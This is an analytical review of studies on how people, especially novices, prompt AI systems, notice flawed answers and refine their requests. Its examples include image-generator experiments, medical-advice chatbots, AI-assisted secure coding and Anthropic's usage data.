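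Another student asked ChatGPT "what is wrong with my code" without including any code, then pasted the code in and tried again. They later said ChatGPT had helped "validate" their initial problem solving, although it had given them a complete solution to work from. Prather and colleagues call this an illusion of competence. The students who did well mostly used AI to write code they had already planned, and ignored suggestions that didn't fit.

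The contrast between what students did and what they said afterwards is convincing in these cases, but nobody tested what the students could do alone, so the size of the illusion is unknown. The study also had no group without AI, though an earlier study with the same exercise, carried out before such tools existed, found five of the eight difficulties. The other three were new: being interrupted by suggestions, being misled by them, and falling behind in the course without realising it. Students with lower grades had more of these. AI may have widened the gap between strong and weak students, as the title suggests, or the observers may mostly have seen an existing gap.

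### What people do with an answer they dislike

In everyday use, people often say that an answer is bad without saying what is wrong with it. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT conversations, quotes messages such as "thats still wrong" and "ur wrong", which give the model almost no information for correcting the answer. Frustrated messages were also among the strongest signs that a student would not continue the conversation.

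Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, collected 307 conversations from 107 people, who marked 511 occasions when an answer dissatisfied them. Most often, ChatGPT had misunderstood what they wanted, but they rated inaccurate information as the most serious problem. The researchers then coded the prompt that followed each of these answers. Some people repeated their request, while others spelled out their intention, pointed out and corrected an error, or changed the task. Often they did nothing about the problem. Spelling out the intention was common and effective, which fits the finding that missing content matters most. When people did try something, 72% of the problems remained unresolved.

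People who knew little about how language models work were more likely to repeat their prompt or do nothing. They may not have known what else to try, or they may have cared less about the task. The paper is inconsistent about what bothered them. According to its abstract, they had more complaints about accuracy, whereas its introduction mentions answers that were too general or unoriginal. The difference matters because more complaints about accuracy might mean that people can spot factual errors without knowing much about AI. In either case, the study includes only answers that people disliked, so it can't show how many errors they missed.

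People may also see no need to learn a better method. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people asked an AI assistant for help with unfamiliar software. One thought it worked "same as a search engine", and another typed keywords from the task and then needed several rounds of clarification. Only two broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted. Participants called the written advice on prompting "not necessary", because they found it faster to keep trying. Such advice may not be enough for someone who doesn't know the subject. A student interviewed for *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning* (2024) asked, "how are you supposed to know those right questions, right?"

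### A murder mystery in 45 groups

In August 2026, Christopoulos, Mystakidis and colleagues published *How does collaborative prompting behaviour develop and relate to effectiveness in problem-solving*, the most direct challenge to the idea that experience matters. They observed 171 secondary and university students who worked in 45 groups to investigate a fictional death. The groups could use any AI tool, but the tools had no access to the case files, so students had to type in or summarise the evidence. Each group received a score out of 100, with 40 points for identifying the culprit and 20 each for speed, correct interpretation of the evidence and quality of reasoning.

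The researchers sorted 470 prompts into two main types. Groups used lower-order prompts to find facts, get explanations or interpret a piece of evidence. They used higher-order prompts to get judgements, organise the evidence or check the reasoning. Two coders agreed well on a sample (kappa = 0.87). On average, higher-order prompts made up 40% of a group's prompts in the first half of its session and 68% in the second.

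Groups with a larger share of higher-order prompts scored higher (*r* = 0.40). A share ten percentage points higher was associated with a score about 2.3 points higher. With only 45 groups, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.62, so the relationship could be weak or quite strong.

Higher-order prompts may be a result of progress as well as a cause, because a group that has understood the evidence has something to organise. The categories are also rough. A prompt that asks the AI to name the most likely murderer might count as higher-order because it calls for a judgement, even if the students leave that judgement entirely to the AI. *Coordination Regimes in Student–GenAI Interaction* similarly argues that good interaction involves more than asking higher-level questions.

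Neither prior experience with AI (*r* = 0.14) nor self-reported checking (*r* = 0.13) was reliably related to the score. These results are too weak to support Christopoulos and colleagues' suggestion that conversation may protect people from the passive acceptance found with older automation. The confidence interval for experience runs from about −0.16 to 0.42, which includes a relationship as large as the one they found for higher-order prompts.

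The groups also barely differed in average experience or checking, partly because each average combined three to five people. If every group contains a similar mixture of experienced and inexperienced students, comparing groups can't show whether experience helps. Of the 171 students, 160 had used generative AI before, so the study had few complete beginners. The study measured checking with one question about students' habits but counted prompts that checked the AI's reasoning as higher-order, so some of the benefit of checking may appear in the result for higher-order prompts.

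### Which experience helps

The only experience measured in the mystery game study was how long and how often students had used generative AI. This use may have made them familiar with the tools without teaching them a method for using them. Students with more experience found the tools easier to use, but that doesn't show they could tell what an answer lacked.

The evidence for domain experience is better. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, prompts from students who had programmed outside their introductory course had a 24% chance of producing working code, compared with 17% for prompts from other students. The software found everyone's errors, so this advantage must have come from writing and revising prompts. This suggests that domain experience helps people supply the content of prompts as well as judge answers, although students who program in their spare time may also be more interested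 or more persistent.

Both groups' chances of success were still low, so a little more experience did not make prompting easy. But all of these students were beginners, and none of the studies gave experienced programmers the same exercises, so the researchers can't say how much sooner an expert would have thought of rounding the bill.

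## Experiments in which people prompt repeatedly

When someone revises a prompt and gets a better answer, the improvement may come from the new prompt, a better model or luck. Researchers can separate these by assigning models at random and running the same prompts more than once. The largest experiment of this kind used pictures, so people could easily see what was wrong with the output. People often can't do this when they ask a chatbot about their symptoms or for secure computer code.

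### Ten tries at copying a picture

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered tasks with 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts. In the first, from December 2023, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target picture by describing it to an image generator. The target stayed on the screen beside their attempts. They had 25 minutes to send at least ten prompts, and earned $4, plus $8 if their best image put them in the top 20% of participants.

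The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of OpenAI's image generator: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 rewriting every prompt first. Participants didn't know which version they had. The generators didn't retain earlier prompts, so each prompt had to describe the whole picture. The researchers explained this in the instructions, but many people still referred to their first prompt in their second, and scores fell on the second try before recovering.

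One target image showed a woman with a basket of groceries. A successful prompt mentioned her blond hair, surgical mask, black gloves, white T-shirt and red basket. A weaker one asked for a stock photo of a woman with groceries "during the pandemic" and specified only the gloves. As with the student programmers, the weaker prompt mainly lacked information.

The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and using a neural network called CLIP to measure how similar each one was to the target. They averaged the ten results so that a single lucky image wouldn't make a prompt look good. Scores averaged about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2 (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The share of nouns and adjectives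 was about the same, so the extra words probably described more of the picture.

### Separating the user from the model

The gain could have come from the better generator or from the longer prompts, so the researchers ran the prompts written for each generator on both generators. The table shows average scores relative to those of DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by people using | Images generated by | Difference in similarity |
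|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not significant) |

Only the generator changes in the second row, so its 0.0084, or 51% of the gain, is the generator's contribution. Only the prompts change between the second row and the third, and the researchers estimate their contribution at 0.0079, or 48%. (They fitted a separate statistical model for each part, so the two don't add up exactly to the total.) The last row shows that the newer prompts helped only when the generator could use the extra detail.

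The two groups had no reason to write different prompts until they saw their first images. Their prompts must have diverged because people responded to what their generator could do, which makes this unusually good evidence that ordinary people refine prompts usefully. However, the estimate that users contributed about half of the gain is imprecise. The p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015 for their contribution, which could be anything from a small part of the gain to most of it.

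The 48% also doesn't measure the total value of refinement, because people with DALL-E 2 revised their prompts too. According to the 2025 preprint by Jahani and colleagues, scores rose by about 0.0011 per try with DALL-E 2 and 0.0021 with DALL-E 3, or about 0.010 and 0.019 over nine revisions. For people with DALL-E 3, revising therefore raised scores about as much as the upgrade did.

### When software rewrites the prompt

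Software could refine prompts for novices who find it hard. In the third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without telling the user, usually by adding detail. This group scored only 0.0069 higher than the DALL-E 2 group, so rewriting removed 58% of the gain from upgrading to DALL-E 3 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The scores themselves were only about 1% lower than with plain DALL-E 3. MIT Sloan describes performance as 58% worse, but that figure is the share of the gain that was lost.

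GPT-4 received the user's prompt but not the target image, so any detail it added could be wrong. If someone wrote "a woman holding a basket", it might add a sunny market that wasn't in the target. Hidden rewriting could also make it harder to learn from mistakes, because users couldn't tell whether a change in the image came from their own edit or from GPT-4's.

The comparison probably understates the harm from rewriting, because the researchers could not switch rewriting off completely. GPT-4 still altered 59% of the prompts in the group whose prompts were meant to stay unchanged, though less heavily.

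### Designing a logo

In the second task, from the summer of 2025, 1,857 people used the same three systems to design a logo. One brief described Green Pine Brewery, a family business in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley on its beer labels. Participants knew what the logo had to include, but they had no target to copy.

Without a target, the researchers needed another way to measure quality. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compare nearly 21 million pairs of logos and choose the one that better met each brief. They then used the Bradley–Terry method to turn these choices into scores. In its standard form, the probability that logo *i* beats logo *j* depends on the difference between their scores:

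*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ)))

DALL-E 3 raised the average score by 0.81, so a typical DALL-E 3 logo would beat a typical DALL-E 2 logo about 69% of the time. Running the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 produced 93% of this gain. The other 7% came from changes in the prompts and wasn't statistically significant, although people with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about 25% longer. Automatic rewriting did no clear harm this time, with an estimated 3.2% increase in the benefit of DALL-E 3 and a confidence interval from −5.6% to 12.1%.

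Jahani and colleagues conclude that refinement matters much more when there is a fixed goal. This is plausible because a detail added by GPT-4 that spoils a copy may improve a logo. But the scoring could also hide the value of refinement. When the researchers asked people to judge about 19,000 pairs, the judges often disagreed, and for some briefs they agreed hardly more than by chance. If a participant spent nine prompts moving a logo towards her own idea of a good beer label, the language model might not score it higher. The researchers also generated only one image per logo prompt, which made individual scores noisier. They ran the tasks 18 months apart with different people.

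### Who gained most

In the picture task, the upgrade raised the lowest scores most, with an estimated gain of about 0.022, compared with 0.011 for the highest scores. Most of this narrowing of the gap came from the generator, and the researchers found no clear difference in how much changed prompts helped at different score levels.

The researchers set these levels by ranking people separately on each try, so someone could rank near the top after one prompt and near the bottom after the next. The result therefore doesn't show that novices refine prompts as well as experts do. The preprint calls the levels "skill", but the published version more carefully calls them "outcome quantiles".

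The researchers had expected more skilled users to benefit more from changing their prompts. They based this on a formula for the quality of a result:

*Q* = 1 − *e*^(−*θsx*)

Here *θ* is the model's capability, *s* is the user's skill and *x* is the effort the user puts into prompting. Users choose the effort that maximises *Q* − *kx*, where *k* is the penalty for each unit of effort. The quality at that effort is 1 − *k*/(*θs*).

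Suppose *k* is 0.05 and an upgrade doubles capability from 0.5 to 1. A novice with a skill of 0.3 improves from 0.67 to 0.83, and an expert with a skill of 0.9 improves from 0.89 to 0.94. The gap between them halves, which fits the narrowing in the experiment. But if both had kept up their old effort, they would have reached 0.89 and 0.99. The formula assumes that people try less hard when the model is better, so changed prompts make a negative contribution whenever effort is only a small burden, as the researchers assume it is. The participants in the experiment instead wrote longer prompts and got better results from them, so the formula is useful for defining the two contributions but poor at predicting how people behave.

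Participants' backgrounds also gave little reason to think that experience using AI helps. In the preprint, frequent users of generative AI scored lower on average, as did frequent programmers, while people who used critical thinking at work scored higher. Frequent AI users also changed their prompts more from one try to the next, whereas the most successful participants tended to build on what they had. These are correlations based on self-reports, and frequent users may simply have made less effort. Holtz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the best prompters were people who could "express ideas clearly in everyday language", but the experiment did not test that ability independently.

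### What a visible target changes

A simpler explanation for why experience helped so little may be that participants could see the target image. Anyone can see that a picture lacks a surgical mask when the target beside it has one. In the simple model of detection and repair, showing the target raises everyone's detection rate, which removes much of the novice's handicap and leaves mainly differences in repair. This is an inference, because the researchers did not hide the target from some participants for comparison.

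In another analysis, the researchers generated more images from each prompt to tell when a participant had been lucky and got a better image than the prompt usually produced. After a lucky image, people kept more of their prompt, wrote slightly more and did better on the next try than people who had been unlucky. Since luck is random, this suggests that people judged the image they saw and that their judgement shaped the next prompt. They also credited the prompt for good luck, much as the novices using the cooking chatbot did.

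But people can see a flaw and still fail to fix it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), Vafa, Bentley and colleagues also asked people to reproduce images, using ten generators. Raters found the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time. When people could revise their prompts several times, they got closer to the target in only 62% of cases. Software that edited the first prompt without any information about the target could match more than half of the improvement. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having several tries rather than from skill.

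### Medical advice with no answer to compare

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has no correct diagnosis on the screen to compare with its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well 1,298 UK adults managed in this situation. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that counted as relevant.

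The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website. People with a language model had to send it at least one message and could send as many as they liked. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at identifying conditions, with the control group having 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant one.

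### Where the right answers got lost

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on average. They mentioned one in about 69% of their conversations with participants, and fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points during the conversations, and by at least 34 more after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

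Incomplete prompts explain part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues examined 30 conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. Only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario, for example, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The scenario contained these facts, so the participants had the information but didn't know which parts mattered.

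Two people given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but only the person told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly. The other person left out this important warning sign, much as the employee failed to mention her job status.

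Some of the first loss came from the models. They sometimes gave too much weight to an unimportant phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia", or added wrong suggestions after right ones. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, while the researchers had asked the models directly for relevant conditions. Thirty conversations are too few to show how much each problem contributed.

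The second loss looks more like a failure of judgement. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

Automation bias can't explain this loss. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it included any relevant condition, and they didn't deduct points for wrong ones. Participants would have scored much higher, about 69%, if they had relied on the model more and copied every suggestion. They may still have relied on some wrong suggestions, but their main difficulty was telling good suggestions from bad ones.

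A few participants found ways around this difficulty. One redirected a conversation about kidney stones after the model misunderstood the symptoms. Another seems to have deliberately held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions. Testing the model this way requires some idea of how the symptom should affect the answer, but not medical training.

The contrast with the picture task fits the idea that novices refine prompts well only when they can see what is wrong. But the two experiments differ in many other ways. The picture task required ten prompts and offered a large bonus, whereas a medical participant could stop after one message. Bean and colleagues also didn't test doctors using the chatbots, so their results can't show how much medical expertise would have helped. A better test would give all participants the same medical scenarios and tell half of them, after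 each reply, whether it included a relevant condition.

Better models might solve more of the problem by asking better questions than by knowing more medicine, because the 2024 models in this study already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and the well-organised case that a medical test usually supplies the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and history alone matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

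### Distrust and safer code

Code can contain obvious and hidden flaws at the same time. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues asked people to write a function in C that turns 7000000 into "7,000,000". One participant's AI assistant first replied in JavaScript, so the participant added "function in c" to the prompt. The next version left out the commas, so the participant added "with commas". Both additions worked, but the final code set aside too little memory for its result and mishandled very large numbers. The participant's tests caught neither problem.

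In the study, 47 participants, mostly university students, worked on five programming tasks, some with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and others without AI. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. On a database task, for example, 36% of them left the code open to an attack that slips commands into a form, compared with 7% of the control group. Yet on average they believed their answers were more secure.

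Among people with the assistant, those who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. On a task about restricting access to files, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those whose code was insecure. People who put more work into their prompts, for instance by supplying code for the assistant to build on, were more likely to produce secure code, while those who repeatedly pasted the assistant's output into their next prompt were less likely to do so.

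Perry and colleagues measured trust, prompting and the quality of the result in the same people, so their findings bear directly on the claim about the two biases. If over-trust stops people from looking for flaws, people with less trust should revise more and produce better work. The planted-error experiments could test only whether over-trust stops people from looking for flaws.

The correlation doesn't prove the claim, however, because knowledge of security could explain both the distrust and the better code. People who know about security have good reason to distrust the assistant, and they also know what to ask for. Participants with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs on the encryption task, compared with 22% for the others. Also, participants rated their trust after the tasks, so someone who had caught the assistant making a mistake may have trusted it less as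 a result.

Some of the comparisons also rest on very few people. On a task about digital signatures, the average trust rating was 1.0 among people who wrote secure answers and 3.53 among those who wrote insecure ones. But only 3% of people with the assistant wrote a secure answer, which, judging by the paper's percentages, was one person. Much of the improvement may also not have come from prompting. 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced, so people seem to have fixed the code by hand.

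More recent studies suggest that distrust alone doesn't lead people to refine their prompts. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the 14 participating developers said they didn't fully trust AI with security. But none mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two noticed unstated security problems without a hint, a pattern that held across experience levels. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) told participants that their code's security would be evaluated, but only two explicitly considered security in their prompts. When the researchers later wrote prompts aimed at security, the same assistant corrected some of the mistakes, so participants could have got safer code if they had known what to ask for.

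## Usage records and surveys of everyday use

People in experiments work on tasks chosen by researchers, usually for an hour or two. Records of everyday chatbot use cover a very large number of tasks that people bring themselves, and researchers can use them to compare people who signed up last week with people who signed up last year. Surveys and interviews can cover what people do outside the chat window, such as a teacher copying a worksheet into a document and rewriting half of it.

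Experience is not randomly assigned in usage records, just as it isn't in the experiments that compare novices with experts. There is also usually no known right answer, so records can show how often people question an answer, but not how often they accept a wrong one. For example, if the employee with the home office thanks the chatbot for its answer of $600 and closes the window, her conversation looks like any other that ended well.

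Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and has a commercial interest in showing that people can learn to use it well. Anthropic (2026) describes its method in an account of sharing usage data with outside researchers. A researcher writes a question about the conversations, Claude answers it for each one, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and percentages. This protects users' privacy, but Claude can put conversations in the wrong category if the question is badly worded, and nobody can read the originals to check.

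### Revising more and questioning less

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact, in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, users built on earlier exchanges to refine their work instead of accepting the first response. These conversations contained an average of 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. They were also 5.6 times as likely to include a user questioning Claude's reasoning.

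The 85.7% figure overstates how often people refine prompts in general, because the sample contained only conversations with several exchanges. It excluded everyone who asked one question and accepted the answer, the group automation bias would affect most.

Conversation length could also explain part of the link between refining and questioning. Suppose users are equally critical, and each message has a 5% chance of questioning the reasoning. A two-message conversation then has about a 10% chance of including such a question, and a ten-message conversation has about a 40% chance. Anthropic advises people to treat the first response as a starting point, which may be good advice, but the company acknowledges that its data are only correlational. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes an evaluation of AI agents in which clarifying the goal was associated with higher scores, but the number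 of turns was not.

The index also shows what people do when the output looks finished. In 12.3% of conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. The table compares these conversations with the others.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
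| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work | +9.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

These figures imply that people refined their work in about 94% of conversations with an artifact and 84.5% of those without one. People revised more often but questioned less when there was an artifact, so a high rate of revision is poor evidence that they are finding mistakes. The index might well count the employee's message about her 120 square feet as refinement.

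Anthropic suggests that people may treat polished work as finished, which would fit the idea that fluent output makes readers overconfident. It also offers two explanations that don't involve overconfidence. A page design contains fewer facts to check than a legal analysis, and people may test an app or show a draft to a colleague outside the conversation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to show the same content as plain text to some people and as a formatted document to others.

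Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, one of the outside groups Anthropic gave access to, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output. Over half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. The lab also found that friction was common but often productive, because seeing Claude misunderstand a request led people to clarify it.

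The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of AI conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Rates from one set of users may therefore not apply to another.

### New users and those who stayed

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) used a sample of a million conversations from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The long-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. They might have brought easier tasks, so the report also compared people within narrow categories of task, such as valuing a particular company. This reduced the difference to about 3 points. After further adjustments for the model, the country and whether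 the task was for work, the difference was about 4 points.

Long-standing users also revised their work with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a whole task. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, said the analysis shows that "you can develop skills" for getting more value from a language model. The report itself says only that the results are consistent with learning by doing, and it warns of survivorship bias because the data exclude people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude.

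Survivorship alone could produce a gain as large as Anthropic's adjusted estimate of 4 points. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed in 55% of their conversations and half in 75%, for an average of 65%. Nobody improves, but over the next six months 35 of the less successful people and 15 of the more successful people give up. The 50 who remain have an average of 69%. Comparing people within the same task doesn't solve this problem, because the people who left may have been doing the same tasks less well.

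Early adopters may also have been different from the start. According to Anthropic, the amount of schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rises by almost a year for each year since sign-up. Using Claude is unlikely to educate people that quickly, so much of the rise probably reflects who signed up early and what jobs they have. Anthropic sees a similar pattern in poorer countries, where few people use Claude but some of their tasks are more complex, because technically minded early adopters still dominate.

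The measure of success is another weakness. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it might have passed the employee's because she asked for a figure and got one. It might have rated the same conversation lower if an accountant had caught the error and complained. If long-standing users were easier to satisfy, their success rate would be higher even if their answers were no better.

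### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, a programming agent that edits files and runs commands. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. The rise in automatic approval therefore doesn't by itself show that users grow complacent.

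Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more mistakes. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt, so part of the increase may come from users no longer approving each action. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance.

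Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which is a form of prompt refinement. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares are the same at every level of experience, interruptions that added context or corrected Claude rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. Nobody counted the bad actions that users let through, so the records can't show whether approving more led to more omission errors. Anthropic points out that programmers can test their output, whereas in other fields checking may take as much expertise as doing the work.

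Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Such a question would have helped the employee. It is less clear how often Claude asks the right question, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

### Knowledge of the task

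The usage records most relevant to novices separate knowledge of the task from time spent with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to rate users' expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The ratings depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can therefore count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script must enforce.

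Claude also judged how each session ended. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. The researchers compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group.

| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
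| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% (all other levels) |

"Trouble" here includes errors, failed tests and signs of frustration. The rows about trouble are the closest measure of a repair rate in the usage records, though they describe whole sessions, not single prompts. Novices recovered less often and gave up more often than more experienced users, even though something had visibly gone wrong. Most of the improvement was between novice and intermediate users, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject provides most of the benefit.

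Being a programmer mattered much less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs.

The ratings are partly circular, however, because Claude judged both the user and the outcome from the same transcript. Someone who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and the tests also provide the evidence for a verified success. When a session goes badly for other reasons, Claude may also have to correct the user more often, which lowers the user's expertise rating. The looser measure of success doesn't require firm evidence and still shows a 14-point gap, so testing alone can't explain the difference. A fairer comparison would rate expertise before the session began.

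### What workers say about checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, which fits the theory that trust reduces checking. Those who were more confident in themselves reported more critical thinking, which fits the finding that pathologists who were confident working alone relied less on AI.

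Both results depend on what people noticed and remembered about their own thinking. Some of the confidence in AI may have been justified. A worker who asks for a routine email has good reason to trust the result and little to think critically about, so the type of task could explain the correlation without any over-reliance. Self-confident people may also be more likely to describe a quick look as critical thinking.

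Everyone in the survey described in THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) used AI at least once a week, so the results can't show how complete beginners behave. The workers said they thought critically mainly to ensure the quality of their work. That motive helps only if they can recognise quality, and the survey didn't test whether their checks found any problems.

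### Teachers who stop prompting

Interviews give more detail about what checking involves. For *When the prompting stops*, Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson interviewed 57 teachers at eight schools in Sweden and Australia. The teachers described reviewing, repairing and sometimes completely reworking AI output, often because it was unsuitable for a particular class rather than factually wrong.

In *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material*, Duggan quotes a legal studies teacher in the Australian state of Victoria. Higher-order exam questions in the subject use only the words "discuss", "evaluate" and "analyse", but the AI kept introducing others. Victoria's definition of the principles of justice also leaves out rights, which many countries include. A novice teacher could read a fluent set of questions and miss both problems. Teachers also found that repeated prompting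 made the material more generic and flat.

Selwyn and colleagues argue that better prompting would not solve many of these problems. They are probably right about a teacher's sense of what will interest a particular group, which is hard to write down and may take longer to explain than to apply by hand. The exam example is less convincing, because a prompt could list the three permitted words and include the local definition, and a good current model would have a fair chance of following it. The study relies on the teachers' accounts of their prompts, so it can't show how many repairs a better follow-up prompt would have avoided.

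Still, the interviews show how usage records can mislead. In these records, a teacher who sends one prompt, copies the result and spends 40 minutes rewriting it looks the same as one who accepts it unread. In the simple model of detection and repair, the first teacher has noticed the flaw and fixed it herself. A low rate of follow-up prompts can therefore reflect expertise as well as automation bias.

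Mishra (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, argues that novice teachers often won't recognise that anything is wrong with AI output, and that more workshops on prompting won't help them. But the study interviewed only teachers who were experienced with generative AI and confident about using it, with no comparison group of novices, so his conclusion is an inference from what the experienced teachers said they had to know. Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn (2026), in *Fixing teachers’ problems?*, also describe Swedish teachers repairing AI output, but the same team did the research behind both, so it isn't independent confirmation.

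### Students who feel they know more

In *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy*, Das, Thompson and Bego (2026) compared what students know about AI with what they think they know. In the first week of an introductory course at the University of Louisville, students took a test on generative AI, rated their own abilities and reported how much they had used it. The researchers had 212 usable responses and converted the test scores and self-ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

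| Group | Test score | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Less experience with generative AI (111 students) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| More experience (101 students) | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The more experienced students rated themselves higher but scored slightly lower on the test. The self-ratings differed most on using AI tools (0.70 compared with 0.53) and evaluating them (0.67 compared with 0.54), the skills people need to refine prompts. Across all the students, test scores and self-ratings were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.07).

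The test was a rough one. The researchers discarded nine of its 20 questions because the answers were too inconsistent, and the remaining 11 had a reliability of only 0.53, on a scale where 1 would mean no random error. Random error hides part of any real correlation. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and the self-rating had a reliability of 0.77:

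0.07 / √(0.53 × 0.77) ≈ 0.11

Even the corrected correlation is weak, so the finding that confidence is a poor guide to knowledge still holds. The evidence that experienced students know less is weaker. The difference is about half a question out of 11, and most of the "more experienced" group described their use as only moderate. The students also didn't write any prompts for the survey. Das and colleagues conclude that frequent use may build confidence without understanding, but a single survey can't show how use affected the students. Those who understood less about AI's limits may have been more eager to use it in the first place.

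### Do people learn to prompt by using AI?

More experienced users showed greater confidence in both usage records and self-reports. The more experienced students rated their skills higher, and the more experienced Claude Code users let the agent do more without asking permission. The evidence on whether experienced users are also more able is mixed, since long-standing Claude users had more success but the more experienced students did no better on the test.

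Both could be true, because a person can learn by trial and error which requests work without learning how a language model works or when it fails. Survivorship bias also affects the two samples differently. A student who tried a chatbot, disliked it and stopped would still be in the Louisville survey, probably in the less experienced group, but a Claude user who did the same would no longer appear in Anthropic's data.

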